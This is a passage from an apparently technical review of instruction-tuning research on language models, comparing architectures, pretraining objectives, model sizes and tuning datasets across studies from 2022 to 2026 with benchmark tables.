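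*Block-Based Double Decoders*, a 2026 paper on a new architecture, still treats an encoder-decoder with span corruption as a strong baseline, in line with the 2022 result. But prefix language modelling, which failed in the 2022 experiment, may work in other settings. Zhang, Cheng and colleagues used it to pretrain encoder-decoders on about ten times as much text, and their models performed about as well as decoder-only ones after tuning.

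In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma*, Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues compared prefix language modelling with a mixture of gap-filling objectives in encoder-decoders built from pretrained decoders. After instruction tuning, prefix language modelling scored 46.4 to the mixture's 42.4 in the model with two 2-billion-parameter stacks, and 62.9 to 61.5 in the model with two 9-billion-parameter stacks. However, the comparison favoured prefix language modelling, because only the prefix models also learned from a teacher model's predicted probabilities.

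### A lead of nine points on one suite and one on the other

After tuning, the encoder-decoder with span corruption led the ordinary causal decoder by 9.2 points on T0-Eval but by only 0.9 on EAI-Eval. Wang and colleagues pretrained each combination of architecture and objective only once, so the 0.9-point lead is hard to distinguish from no difference.

The choice of tasks affected which architecture did better more than the wording of the prompts did. Prompts were a plausible cause because BigScience had first used the T0-Eval prompts with an encoder-decoder, while the GPT-3 team had adjusted theirs by hand to suit a causal decoder. The GPT-3 prompts also yielded higher accuracy than the average T0 prompt on the same task, for every model. To separate the two influences, Wang and colleagues used EAI-Eval's prompts throughout and separated the datasets that T0-Eval also contains from those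 it doesn't. Encoder-decoders still did better on the shared datasets, while causal decoders did much better on the rest.

Much of the causal decoder's strength came from LAMBADA, where the task of predicting a passage's last word is very close to next-token prediction. A 30-point advantage on one of 31 datasets raises the average by about one point, which is roughly the encoder-decoder's entire lead. EAI-Eval also gives more weight to factual and science questions, whereas T0-Eval consists mainly of tasks that require relating one piece of text to another.

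A later, far less controlled comparison from the same project shows how much the task matters. Sutawika and colleagues tuned the decoder-only BLOOM, with 176 billion parameters, and mT5, a multilingual version of T5 with 13 billion, on the same multilingual data. They called the tuned models BLOOMZ and mT0. The scores below are average accuracies with English prompts.

| Held-out test | BLOOMZ, 176 billion | mT0, 13 billion |
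|---|---|---|
| XCOPA (completion) | 72.5 | 81.4 |
| XStoryCloze (completion) | 81.7 | 82.0 |
| XWinograd (coreference) | 60.1 | 70.5 |
| XNLI (entailment) | 53.0 | 48.2 |

Despite having less than a tenth of the parameters, the encoder-decoder was clearly ahead on two tests, though it was behind on entailment. Sutawika and colleagues credit its overall lead to the architecture, span corruption and longer pretraining (mT5 had trained on 1 trillion tokens and BLOOM on 366 billion), but their comparison can't separate the effects of the three.

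### The weakest base model gained the most

The causal decoder had the highest average on both suites before tuning, but the encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption had the highest afterward. This change was due more to the pretraining objective than to the architecture, because the three models pretrained on language modelling ranked in the same order on EAI-Eval before and after tuning.

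The halfway versions, with 84 billion tokens of pretraining, show the reversal best. Wang and colleagues published EAI-Eval scores for all six pairs of these versions before and after tuning, so the tuning gain can be calculated for each pair.

| Architecture | Pretraining objective | Before | After | Tuning gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal decoder | next-token prediction | 42.4 | 49.0 | 6.6 |
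| Non-causal decoder | prefix language modelling | 42.2 | 46.3 | 4.1 |
| Encoder-decoder | prefix language modelling | 39.6 | 43.2 | 3.6 |
| Causal decoder | span corruption | 37.8 | 45.8 | 8.0 |
| Non-causal decoder | span corruption | 37.7 | 49.0 | 11.3 |
| Encoder-decoder | span corruption | 34.6 | 49.0 | 14.4 |

Before instruction tuning, the encoder-decoder pretrained with span corruption scored within two points of guessing and nearly eight points below the causal decoder. After tuning, the two were level. A model trained only to fill gaps has not practiced continuing a prompt, so its untuned score is a poor measure of what it has learned. Much of the encoder-decoder's 14.4-point gain presumably came from learning to answer in the expected way, which the causal decoder could already do to some extent.

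A large tuning gain can therefore simply mean that the base model was hard to use without tuning. Untuned scores are also a risky way to choose a model for tuning. At the halfway point, the encoder-decoder with span corruption had the lowest untuned score of the six models, but after tuning it was already 6.6 points ahead of the causal decoder on T0-Eval.

### Adding span corruption to a finished decoder

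These results made it hard for BigScience to choose one model. The causal decoder was the best without tuning, and Wang and colleagues expected it to be better at open-ended writing, but the encoder-decoder was the best after tuning. They looked for a way to get both kinds of model without doing two full pretraining runs.

The proposed recipe starts with a causal decoder pretrained on next-token prediction. Developers keep a copy of it for general use, then remove the causal mask over the input and continue pretraining with span corruption. Instruction tuning comes last. The decoder has already learned much of what it needs before the switch, so it took 51 billion tokens of span corruption to reach the loss that a non-causal decoder trained from scratch reached after 168 billion.

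The opposite order, span corruption followed by next-token prediction, also works but takes more compute. The table compares the pretraining compute needed to obtain both models, in units of one full run.

| Route | Tokens for the second model | Total cost |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction, then span corruption | 51 billion | 1.3 |
| Span corruption, then next-token prediction | 105 billion | 1.6 |
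| Two separate runs | 168 billion | 2.0 |

To test whether the extra stage of span corruption helped, Wang and colleagues trained another causal decoder on the same 51 billion tokens with further next-token prediction, then tuned both models. The span-corruption model scored 54.9 on T0-Eval, compared with 52.1 for the next-token model, and 52.3 on EAI-Eval, compared with 51.3. The advantage on EAI-Eval is doubtful, because a version of the next-token model that differed only in its attention pattern during tuning also scored 52.3. On T0-Eval, the span-corruption model almost matched the non-causal decoder pretrained on span corruption from the start, which scored 55.2.

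The recipe closed only part of the gap with the encoder-decoder, which still scored 5.7 points higher on T0-Eval. Wang and colleagues also tried to turn the encoder-decoder into a causal decoder by leaving the encoder's input empty. They stopped when it became clear that this would work less well than training a decoder from scratch.

For BLOOM, BigScience followed the first half of the recipe and pretrained a causal decoder with next-token prediction. Le Scao, Wang and colleagues (2022) cite the experiment as their reason for this choice in *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?*, and write that they would consider adapting and tuning the model later. Sutawika and colleagues made BLOOMZ by tuning the published BLOOM models without adapting them first.

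In *Transcending Scaling Laws with 0.1% Extra Compute*, Tay, Wei and colleagues at Google (2022) tried something similar on PaLM, a larger decoder-only model. They continued training it with bidirectional input attention on a mixture of half prefix language modelling and half span corruption. For the 540-billion-parameter version, this took 1.3 billion tokens, or 0.16% more compute, and scores rose on 21 of 26 language tasks. The tests were zero-shot and one-shot, without instruction tuning. The results show that a small amount of span corruption can improve a very large decoder, but not that it makes instruction tuning work better.

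Two studies from 2025 tested the switch of objectives more directly, in models with at most 1 billion parameters, and reached different conclusions. Both used encoder-only models, which process text without generating any, and masked language modelling, which is similar to span corruption but has the model restore hidden tokens in place. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2025) trained 38 models and found that next-token prediction followed by masking worked better than masking alone at equal compute. Further training with masking also worked better when the model had already been pretrained on next-token prediction than when it had been pretrained on masking.

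Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, found that switching objectives after pretraining worked less well than using the right objective from the start. They gave pretrained decoders up to 50 billion tokens of masked training. On an entailment test, a converted decoder with 1 billion parameters still scored below an ordinary encoder with 400 million.

The length of the second stage may explain much of the disagreement. Weller and colleagues had pretrained on about 2 trillion tokens, so the new objective added at most 2.5%. Wang and colleagues added 30%, and Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues added about 50% in their longest runs on finished models. If the benefit depends on this percentage, the recipe would need far more than 51 billion tokens for a modern decoder. But both 2025 studies fine-tuned their models on one task at a time, so neither measured generalisation to held-out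 tasks. It is also unclear why switching objectives sometimes helps. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining*, a 2026 paper, notes that neither study analysed this.

### One size, unequal parameters and short pretraining

Wang and colleagues matched compute, so their encoder-decoders had more than twice as many parameters as their decoders. The extra parameters alone did not produce the lead, since the encoder-decoder with prefix language modelling had just as many and came last, but the lead may still have depended on them. Testing this would have required an encoder-decoder of about 5 billion parameters or a decoder of about 11 billion, and the study included neither.

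The training settings could also have favoured the encoder-decoder with span corruption, the combination that performed best. The team based much of its pretraining setup on T5's, which Google had developed for that combination, and took its tuning settings from T0. Choosing a learning rate separately for each model might have narrowed the differences, particularly for the causal decoder.

By later standards, 168 billion tokens is very little pretraining. It is about 35 tokens per parameter for the decoders and 15 for the encoder-decoders, while the data for Gemma 2 totaled 8 trillion tokens, nearly 50 times as much. More pretraining seems to have added little for the best-scoring combination of architecture and objective. T0's base model had trained on 7.6 times as many tokens of span corruption, yet T0 scored only 1.9 points higher on T0-Eval and 0.9 higher on EAI-Eval. The causal decoder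 has no similar reference point. Its deficit on T0-Eval grew from 6.6 to 9.2 points as pretraining doubled, so it was not catching up within the range that Wang and colleagues tested, but developers now pretrain on far more tokens than that.

The experiment also tested each architecture at only one size. Wang and colleagues hoped that using models of this scale would make their conclusions more likely to transfer to larger ones, but results from a single size cannot show whether the gain from tuning grows or shrinks as a decoder gets bigger.

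## How the gain changed with model size and number of tasks, 2022 to 2023

Wei and colleagues had measured the effect of model size with about 40 tuning tasks. In 2022 and 2023, other teams tuned families of models on hundreds or thousands of tasks. Tuning helped small decoder-only models on most tests, but the teams' results differed on whether the gain keeps growing with model size.

### Tk-Instruct: scores rise with both tasks and parameters

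In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) expanded the Natural Instructions collection from 61 tasks to 1,616. They held out 12 task categories, which provided 119 English test tasks, and dropped every training task that came from the same dataset as a test task. They then tuned T5 models on the remaining 757 English tasks to make Tk-Instruct.

The tests were few-shot, with a definition of the task and two solved examples in each prompt. They were scored with ROUGE-L, the measure of text overlap that Mishra and colleagues had used. Tuning raised the 11-billion-parameter T5's score from 30.2 to 62.0. The 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 45.0, and InstructGPT, a version OpenAI had trained further with human feedback, scored 52.1. A T5 model trained directly on the test tasks scored 74.3.

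The untuned T5 started very low, though, less than two points above the 28.5 scored by copying the answer from one of the solved examples. Much of the 32-point gain probably came from learning to answer the question at all.

The gain also depended on the style of the prompts. T0, which is the same size as Tk-Instruct and had also been instruction-tuned, scored only 32.3 on this test. Sutawika and colleagues found the reverse on their own prompts, where the multilingual version of Tk-Instruct did much worse than an mT0 model of the same size. Both teams attributed the results to the difference in prompt style. Tk-Instruct's prompts have labelled fields for the definition, input and output, while T0's read more like ordinary requests.

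Wang, Mishra and colleagues then varied the number of tasks and the size of the model. Scores rose roughly with the logarithm of each (score ≈ a + b log N, where N is the number of tasks or parameters), so every doubling of N added about the same number of points.

| T5 model | Tuning tasks | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| 780 million | 757 | 48.0 |
| 3 billion | 128 | 48.4 |
| 3 billion | 757 | 54.3 |
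| 11 billion | 757 | 62.0 |

The first almost fourfold increase in parameters added 6 points, and the second added 8. Increasing the number of tasks sixfold added 6. A smaller model could therefore make up for its size with more tasks, but size still had a large effect at 757 tasks. These are differences in scores after tuning, not in gains, but the two are similar here because even the 11-billion-parameter T5 scored close to the copying baseline before tuning.

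Adding more examples of each task helped little. The 3-billion-parameter model stopped improving at about 64 examples per task, and Wang, Mishra and colleagues warn that using more risks overfitting to the tuning tasks.

### ZeroPrompt: a small model that nearly caught up

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2022) concluded in *ZeroPrompt* that model size matters much less once there are very many tasks. They worked at Recurrent AI, a company that analyses sales calls, and tuned Chinese encoder-decoders pretrained with span corruption. Most of their tasks came from the company's own systems. A typical task was to decide whether a salesperson had told the customer about a discount.

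The table shows the same systems' zero-shot scores on new tasks. Each score is the area under the ROC curve, which is the percent chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing scores 50.

| Parameters | 100 tasks, 128 examples per class | 80 tasks, 1,280 examples per class | 800 tasks, 128 examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 billion | 70.5 | 82.5 | 87.3 |
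| 1.5 billion | 84.0 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| 12 billion | 84.8 | 88.7 | 89.4 |

The largest model led the smallest by 14.3 points with 100 tasks, but by only 2.1 points with 800, at 30 times the computation. Xu and colleagues attribute the narrower gap to the small amount of data in the tuning tasks. On held-out examples of those tasks, the three models had almost the same loss (0.19, 0.17 and 0.19), while their loss on ordinary text fell steadily with size, from 1.9 to 1.5. A small model can learn the tasks about as well as a large one, even though it has learned less from pretraining.

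Wang, Mishra and colleagues write that their results contradict this claim. The two sets of results are easier to reconcile given the test tasks. Most of Xu and colleagues' test tasks were new questions about the same sort of sales call, and they limit their conclusion to cases where training and test tasks are similar. On public datasets, such as sentiment analysis and news classification, the average did not rise steadily as they added company tasks.

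Larger models also had little room to show an advantage on the company's test tasks. T5 models trained directly on ten of those tasks averaged 90.7, and even the smallest model tuned on 800 tasks came within four points of that. Super-NaturalInstructions left more room to improve, since the best tuned model was still 12 points below direct training.

In both studies, adding tasks generally helped more than adding examples. With the total number of examples held equal, training on 800 tasks beat training on 80 at every model size. But the smallest ZeroPrompt model gained 12 points when it got ten times as many examples of slightly fewer tasks, which doesn't fit the finding that more examples stop helping after 64 per task. Wang, Mishra and colleagues looked for that limit only in a 3-billion-parameter model, and smaller models may need more examples of each task.

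### OPT-IML: thousands of tasks on a decoder-only model

Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) tested in *OPT-IML* whether more tasks also help a large decoder-only model. They combined eight collections, including Super-NaturalInstructions and those used to train T0 and FLAN, into 1,991 tasks. They used these to tune OPT, Meta's family of decoder-only models, which had been pretrained to predict the next token on 180 billion distinct tokens.

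They tested the model on three kinds of data: tasks from categories absent from tuning, new tasks from categories it had trained on, and new examples of tasks it had trained on. To catch leaks, they searched for 13-token sequences shared between training and test tasks, and checked by hand about 14,000 pairs of tasks in which more than 1% of the test examples overlapped.

Tuning the 30-billion-parameter OPT on more tasks (16, 64, 256 and then 1,024) raised scores on both groups of unseen tasks and left them flat on tasks the model had trained on. The benefit of more tasks therefore carried over to a decoder-only model about three times the size of the largest Tk-Instruct. Adding more categories of task also helped in zero-shot testing but tended to lower few-shot scores. The effect of categories is hard to interpret because the first four already contained 673 tasks.

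The team also found little benefit from giving large datasets more weight. Capping each dataset's weight at 128 examples worked almost as well as capping it at 4,096. This is loosely consistent with the limit that Wang, Mishra and colleagues found in T5, although the cap changes the mixture of tasks as well as the amount of training on each.

### What happened to the few-shot gain

Iyer and colleagues compared OPT before and after tuning on 14 standard datasets, using the prompts from the original OPT evaluation. With no examples in the prompt, tuning added 7.1 points at 30 billion parameters and 6.8 at 175 billion. With up to 32 examples, it added 3.9 points to the smaller model and only 0.4 to the larger one.

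Taken at face value, the few-shot figures suggest that a large enough decoder can learn from examples in the prompt most of what it would learn from tuning, such as which answers are allowed and what the question means. Tuning would then mainly save users from having to write examples. The results for the untuned OPT models are consistent with this, since 32 examples raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score by 8.5 points and the 30-billion-parameter model's by only 1.3.

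But the pattern depends on one dataset, the entailment test CB. With 32 examples, the untuned 30-billion-parameter OPT scored 5.7% on CB, far below chance, and tuning raised its score to 78.6%. At 175 billion parameters, tuning lowered the score from 70.0% to 53.6%. Removing CB from the published scores reverses the pattern, as the table shows. The table also includes the gains that Iyer and colleagues found on three other sets of prompts.

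| Prompts | Examples in prompt | Gain at 30 billion | Gain at 175 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT's, 14 datasets | 0 | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| OPT's, 14 datasets | up to 32 | 3.9 | 0.4 |
| OPT's, without CB | 0 | 3.5 | 5.5 |
| OPT's, without CB | up to 32 | −1.3 | 1.7 |
| T0's | 0 | 3.4 | 6.7 |
| T0's | 5 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| FLAN's | 0 | 21.7 | 25.1 |
| FLAN's | 5 | 15.2 | 19.8 |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 0 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
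| Super-NaturalInstructions | 5 | 2.1 | 7.8 |

On the other three sets, the larger model gained more from instruction tuning, with or without examples in the prompt. These results therefore only weakly support the claim that the few-shot gain disappears in large decoder-only models. They better support the claim that examples and tuning partly substitute for each other, because the few-shot gain was smaller than the zero-shot gain on every set except T0's prompts.

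The choice of prompts changed the gain far more than model size did. On StoryCloze, where the model picks the right ending for a story, tuning changed the 30-billion-parameter OPT's score from 80.3% to 80.1% with OPT's prompt, and from 55.5% to 90.7% with T0's prompts. OPT's prompts came from GPT-3's, which OpenAI had adjusted to suit untuned decoders, while the T0 score is an average over several prompts written by different people. Part of the gain from tuning is therefore better performance on prompts that nobody has optimised.

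Architecture may also affect how well a tuned model uses examples in its prompt. On T0's test tasks, adding five examples lowered the average score of T0, an encoder-decoder, from 53.8 to 47.8, but raised that of the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML, a decoder-only model, from 53.2 to 55.6. Neither model was tuned on prompts that contained examples. Tk-Instruct, another encoder-decoder, was tuned on prompts with exactly two. On three held-out categories, it scored 46.1 with no examples, 65.3 with two and 58.4 with five. An encoder-decoder can evidently learn to use examples, but Tk-Instruct did best with the same number as in its tuning prompts.

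### Did tuning still harm small decoders?

Instruction tuning helped OPT at both 30 and 175 billion parameters, which Iyer and colleagues contrast with the FLAN results. The findings don't really conflict, because Wei and colleagues found that tuning hurt models with 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped from 68 billion, but tested no sizes in between. The gain at 30 billion only narrows that untested range.

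A smaller OPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, is more relevant. The team added it in OPT-IML-Max, a final set of models tuned on all 1,991 tasks, including those earlier kept for testing. They tested these models on MMLU, the academic exam; BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 difficult tasks; and RAFT, a set of practical text-classification problems.

| Test | Examples in prompt | 1.3 billion | 30 billion | 175 billion |
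|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0 | 23.5 → 34.9 | 24.2 → 46.3 | 27.3 → 49.1 |
| MMLU | 5 | 25.9 → 29.5 | 26.1 → 43.2 | 34.2 → 47.1 |
| BBH | 3 | 27.9 → 26.5 | 28.4 → 30.9 | 30.2 → 35.7 |
| RAFT | 5 | 49.1 → 55.9 | 59.1 → 69.3 | 63.2 → 79.3 |

The smallest model improved on everything except BBH, where it lost 1.4 points. It used settings chosen for the 30-billion-parameter model, a disadvantage that FLAN's small models may have shared. Its MMLU gains are weaker evidence about whether tuning can harm a small model, because guessing scores 25% and the model was already scoring about that. The gain grew with every increase in model size on BBH and RAFT, but on MMLU it grew only up to 30 billion parameters and then levelled off or shrank.

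### BLOOMZ and mT0: a gap that widens with size

Sutawika and colleagues covered the widest range of decoder sizes, with BLOOM models from 560 million to 176 billion parameters. Every model improved on held-out tasks after tuning, and the gain grew considerably with model size.

Much of that trend comes from the low scores of the untuned models. Even the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM scored close to guessing on these tests, which the team attributes to zero-shot testing with prompts that had not been adjusted to the model. When the untuned score stays near chance at every size, the gain is the tuned model's lead over chance, so it can shrink only if the tuned models get worse. These results show that larger decoders become better at held-out tasks after tuning, but they can't show what tuning adds to a decoder that was already good at them.

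The team compared BLOOMZ with the much smaller mT0 on four held-out tests. BLOOMZ scored higher only on XNLI, the entailment test, by 53.0 to 48.2, and this lead was not consistent. The team also tuned versions of both models on data in which they had machine-translated many of the prompts. Between these versions, mT0 led on XNLI with English prompts, 51.3 to 49.0. mT0 also led in all four XNLI comparisons that used translated test prompts, so BLOOMZ led in only one of the six XNLI comparisons.

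mT0 may have benefited from much more pretraining for its size, as well as from its architecture and span corruption. Its pretraining used about 77 tokens per parameter, compared with about 2 for BLOOM. The pretraining text covered 101 languages for mT0's base model and 46 for BLOOM. If anything, the tuning data should have favoured BLOOMZ, because the team matched its mix of languages to BLOOM's pretraining text. A fair test of architecture would need a decoder of about mT0's size with equally long pretraining.

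### Longer answers got worse

Nearly all the gains so far come from tests in which the model picks an option or writes a few words. Sutawika and colleagues also tracked translation and summarisation during tuning. Scores on these tasks jumped at first and then declined, while scores on language understanding kept rising.

The effect of tuning changed with model size on HumanEval, where the model completes a short Python function from its description. The table gives the percentage of problems each model solves in a single attempt.

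| BLOOM model | Untuned | Tuned |
|---|---|---|
| 560 million | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 1.1 billion | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1.7 billion | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 3 billion | 6.5 | 6.3 |
| 7.1 billion | 7.7 | 8.1 |
| 176 billion | 15.5 | 12.1 |

Here the smallest model gained and the largest lost, the opposite of FLAN's pattern. The largest model lost even though its tuning data included programming tasks. Tuned instead on T0's data, which has none, it solved only 6.1% of the problems.

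The loss probably occurred because most target answers were no longer than a sentence. BLOOMZ's programs had 70% fewer characters than BLOOM's. When the team prevented a tuned model from stopping before a minimum length, its score on a translation task rose by 9 points on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with a reference translation. At least some of the loss therefore came from stopping early, which is easier to fix than a lost ability.

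OPT-IML had mixed results on longer or more structured answers. On DART, where the model writes sentences that express facts from a table, tuning raised the 175-billion-parameter model's score from 22.5 to 44.1 with no examples, but only from 48.7 to 49.8 with five. On MultiWOZ, where the model tracks what a customer wants during a conversation, tuning lowered the five-example score from 87.6 to 40.0 at 30 billion parameters and from 79.9 to 59.0 at 175 billion. An average over multiple-choice tests would not have shown these losses.

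### Flan-T5 and Flan-PaLM: better base models gain less on some tests

OPT and BLOOM were weak base models for their size, but Google's PaLM was much stronger. *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* (Shen, Hou and colleagues, 2024) gives MMLU and BBH scores for PaLM and T5 before and after tuning on the same 1,836 tasks, which produced Flan-PaLM and Flan-T5. Neither benchmark was used in tuning. The prompts contained five examples for MMLU and three for BBH.

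| Base model | Parameters | MMLU | Gain | BBH | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | 80 million | 26.7 → 28.7 | 2.0 | 26.7 → 29.1 | 2.4 |
| T5 | 250 million | 25.7 → 35.6 | 9.9 | 27.7 → 30.3 | 2.6 |
| T5 | 780 million | 25.1 → 44.7 | 19.6 | 27.7 → 34.7 | 7.0 |
| T5 | 3 billion | 25.3 → 50.3 | 25.0 | 27.4 → 40.2 | 12.8 |
| T5 | 11 billion | 26.1 → 52.6 | 26.5 | 29.5 → 45.6 | 16.1 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 24.3 → 49.3 | 25.0 | 30.8 → 36.4 | 5.6 |
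| PaLM | 62 billion | 55.1 → 59.6 | 4.5 | 37.4 → 47.5 | 10.1 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 71.3 → 73.5 | 2.2 | 49.1 → 57.9 | 8.8 |

The smallest PaLM is the same size as the FLAN model that got worse, yet it improved on both tests. It was tuned on about 45 times as many tasks, but the prompts also contained examples, so the number of tasks may not fully explain the difference.

For T5, the gain grew with model size on both tests, and the untuned models never scored far above chance on MMLU. For PaLM, the MMLU gain fell sharply between 8 and 62 billion parameters, as the untuned model became able to answer the questions. Less room for improvement doesn't fully explain the drop, because the share of MMLU errors that tuning removed also fell, from 33% for the smallest PaLM to 10% for the middle one and 8% for the largest.

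On BBH, by contrast, the share of errors that tuning removed rose from 8% to 16% to 17%. Whether the gain shrinks in large decoders therefore depends on the test. One plausible reason is that MMLU mostly tests knowledge, which a large base model can already show when given five examples, while BBH tasks often have unusual rules that a few examples don't make clear.

Tuning also helped less on BBH when the models were prompted to write out their reasoning before answering. It added only 1.0, 1.9 and 2.6 points to the scores of the three PaLM models. Without tuning, the largest model scored 63.7 this way, more than it scored after tuning when it had to answer directly.

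Flan-PaLM's results also show that parameter count alone is a poor predictor of benchmark scores. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 49.3 on MMLU and 36.4 on BBH, slightly ahead of the 175-billion-parameter OPT-IML-Max (47.1 and 35.7). Both are decoders tuned on nearly 2,000 tasks, so architecture can't explain why the much larger model did no better. PaLM was pretrained on about 800 billion tokens, more than four times the number of distinct tokens in OPT's pretraining data. The difference in pretraining data also undermines any comparison of OPT-IML with Flan-T5, whose base model was trained on a trillion tokens.

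### Mixtures of experts, including one decoder-only comparison

Shen and colleagues focused on mixtures of experts, almost all of them encoder-decoders. They found that the mixtures gained more from tuning than dense models, in which every token uses all the weights. One mixture, Switch-XXL, needs as much computation per token as the 11-billion-parameter T5. Tuning raised its BBH score from 0.0 to 47.9, and T5's from 29.5 to 45.6. The mixture gained about three times as much but finished only 2.3 points ahead. Most of the difference in gain came from the mixture's low starting score, because it could not produce an acceptable answer before tuning.

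The mixture-of-experts model with the best average score after tuning has 259 billion parameters. Tuning raised its MMLU score from 25.5, no better than guessing, to 65.4. The 62-billion-parameter Flan-PaLM scored 59.6, although it used about three times as much computation per token and its base model was almost 30 points ahead before tuning.

An appendix to *Mixture-of-Experts Meets Instruction Tuning* also reports tuning a decoder-only mixture of experts, at the size label that means 3 billion parameters for a dense T5. The conclusion was that the decoder-only design benefited more from tuning. The paper gives this result only as a chart for that one size and leaves larger decoder-only mixtures to future work.

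## Data and methods from the T5 period tried on decoders of 7 billion parameters and more

In early 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a family of decoder-only models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. Meta had pretrained them on at least 1 trillion tokens, more than five times the distinct tokens in OPT's data, so researchers had a strong decoder they could tune themselves. They also had new tuning datasets, which contain requests like those people type to a chatbot and long answers written by volunteers or commercial models. Super-NaturalInstructions and the Flan Collection, by contrast, turn existing research datasets into instructions, mostly with short answers. The data and methods that had worked best on T5 might not work best on LLaMA.

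### Research tasks against open-ended requests

*How Far Can Camels Go?* describes LLaMA models that were each tuned on one of 12 datasets. Two of the datasets date from the T5 period: Super-NaturalInstructions, with about 97,000 examples, and a 100,000-example sample of the Flan Collection, which covers most of the same tasks. The newer datasets include ShareGPT, which contains chatbot conversations that users shared online, and GPT4-Alpaca, which contains machine-written requests with answers by GPT-4.

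The researchers also made two mixtures. The human mixture combines the Flan sample, a set of worked reasoning examples and two sets of human-written requests and answers. The Tülu mixture adds ShareGPT, GPT4-Alpaca and a machine-written coding dataset. The table gives scores for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

| Tuning data | MMLU | GSM | BBH | TyDiQA | HumanEval | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
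| None | 42.3 | 14.5 | 39.3 | 43.2 | 28.6 | – |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | 49.7 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 50.2 | 12.9 | 4.2 |
| Flan Collection | 50.6 | 20.0 | 40.8 | 47.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 46.9 | 16.5 | 38.8 | 23.5 | 36.6 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | 49.3 | 27.0 | 40.4 | 30.5 | 34.1 | 70.5 |
| Human mixture | 50.2 | 38.5 | 39.6 | 47.0 | 25.0 | 35.0 |
| Tülu mixture | 49.3 | 40.5 | 43.3 | 45.6 | 35.9 | 56.5 |

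GSM contains grade-school maths problems, and TyDiQA contains questions about passages in 11 languages. For the HumanEval scores here, models had ten attempts at each problem. The AlpacaEval score is the percentage of 805 open-ended requests on which GPT-4 preferred the model's answer to that of an older OpenAI model.

The T5-period data did well on the kind of test it was built for. Of the 12 datasets, the Flan Collection produced the highest MMLU score and Super-NaturalInstructions the highest TyDiQA score. But they produced the two lowest AlpacaEval scores, and each cut the HumanEval score by at least 40%.

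The AlpacaEval result partly reflects length. ShareGPT's answers are roughly ten times as long as those in the two older collections, and across the 13-billion-parameter models, win rate correlated at 0.96 with the number of different tokens in a model's answers. GPT-4 preferred the 7-billion-parameter Tülu to a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA tuned on the human mixture, by 48.6 to 43.4, but human judges found the larger model's answers acceptable more often.

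Tuning on Super-NaturalInstructions also hurt BBH performance less than the table suggests, at least in the smaller model. The table's BBH scores come from prompts that ask for written reasoning before the answer. After this tuning, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored only 3.3 with those prompts, but its score when answering directly rose from 32.2 to 37.4. It had apparently stopped writing out its reasoning but could still do the tasks. This doesn't explain the result for the 13-billion-parameter model, whose direct score also fell, from 37.1 to 9.4.

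The researchers used the two older collections on their own only with the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. With larger models, they compared ShareGPT and the two mixtures. The large difference between datasets on HumanEval persisted, with the human mixture lowering scores at all four sizes and the Tülu mixture raising them. On MMLU, where the difference was smaller, the human mixture beat ShareGPT by 1.7 points at 7 billion parameters and 0.9 at 13 billion, but trailed it by 0.9 at 65 billion.

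### The same mixture on weaker and stronger decoders

The researchers tuned every LLaMA size on the Tülu mixture. They later added LLaMA-2, whose 7- and 13-billion-parameter models were trained on twice as many tokens as their predecessors.

| Base model | MMLU | GSM | BBH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 7 billion | 31.5 → 44.8 | 10.0 → 25.0 | 33.0 → 38.5 | 20.5 → 29.1 |
| LLaMA, 13 billion | 42.3 → 49.3 | 14.5 → 40.5 | 39.3 → 43.3 | 28.6 → 35.9 |
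| LLaMA, 30 billion | 54.6 → 57.7 | 36.0 → 53.0 | 49.5 → 51.9 | 42.8 → 48.0 |
| LLaMA, 65 billion | 58.7 → 59.2 | 50.0 → 59.0 | 58.1 → 54.4 | 46.9 → 49.4 |
| LLaMA-2, 7 billion | 41.8 → 49.2 | 12.0 → 37.0 | 39.3 → 44.2 | 26.8 → 33.9 |
| LLaMA-2, 13 billion | 52.0 → 52.3 | 25.0 → 53.0 | 48.9 → 50.6 | 32.5 → 38.9 |

On MMLU, the gain from tuning shrank from 13.3 points in the smallest LLaMA to 0.5 in the largest. The share of errors that tuning removed also fell, from 19% to 1%, so less room for improvement can't account for the smaller gain. Flan-PaLM had shown a similar decline.

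Comparing LLaMA-2 with LLaMA helps separate the effect of size from that of a better base model. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 and the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA had nearly the same untuned scores on MMLU, BBH and HumanEval, and tuning raised both models' scores by nearly the same amount. The gain on these tests therefore seems to depend more on what the base model can already do than on its parameter count. A small model may gain as little as a much larger one if it was pretrained for longer.

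GSM is an exception. Tuning removed 17% of the errors at 7 billion parameters, 18% at 65 billion, and more at the sizes in between. The researchers suggest that tuning does little for abilities that are already strong in the base model, and can make the model lose some of them. The largest LLaMA's drop on BBH could be such a loss, but its score fell only when it wrote out its reasoning. When it answered directly, tuning raised its score from 46.2 to 48.4.

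### LaMini-LM: one dataset, both architectures

LLaMA's results alone can't show whether the older data did badly on open-ended requests because LLaMA is a decoder. *LaMini-LM* (Wu, Waheed and colleagues, 2023) tuned encoder-decoder and decoder-only models on the same 2.58 million instructions. Some of the instructions came from P3, FLAN and other collections. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo generated the rest and wrote all the answers. The table gives zero-shot averages over 15 language benchmarks for some of the models.

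| Base model | Architecture | Parameters | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5 | encoder-decoder | 223 million | 48.9 | 55.8 | 6.9 |
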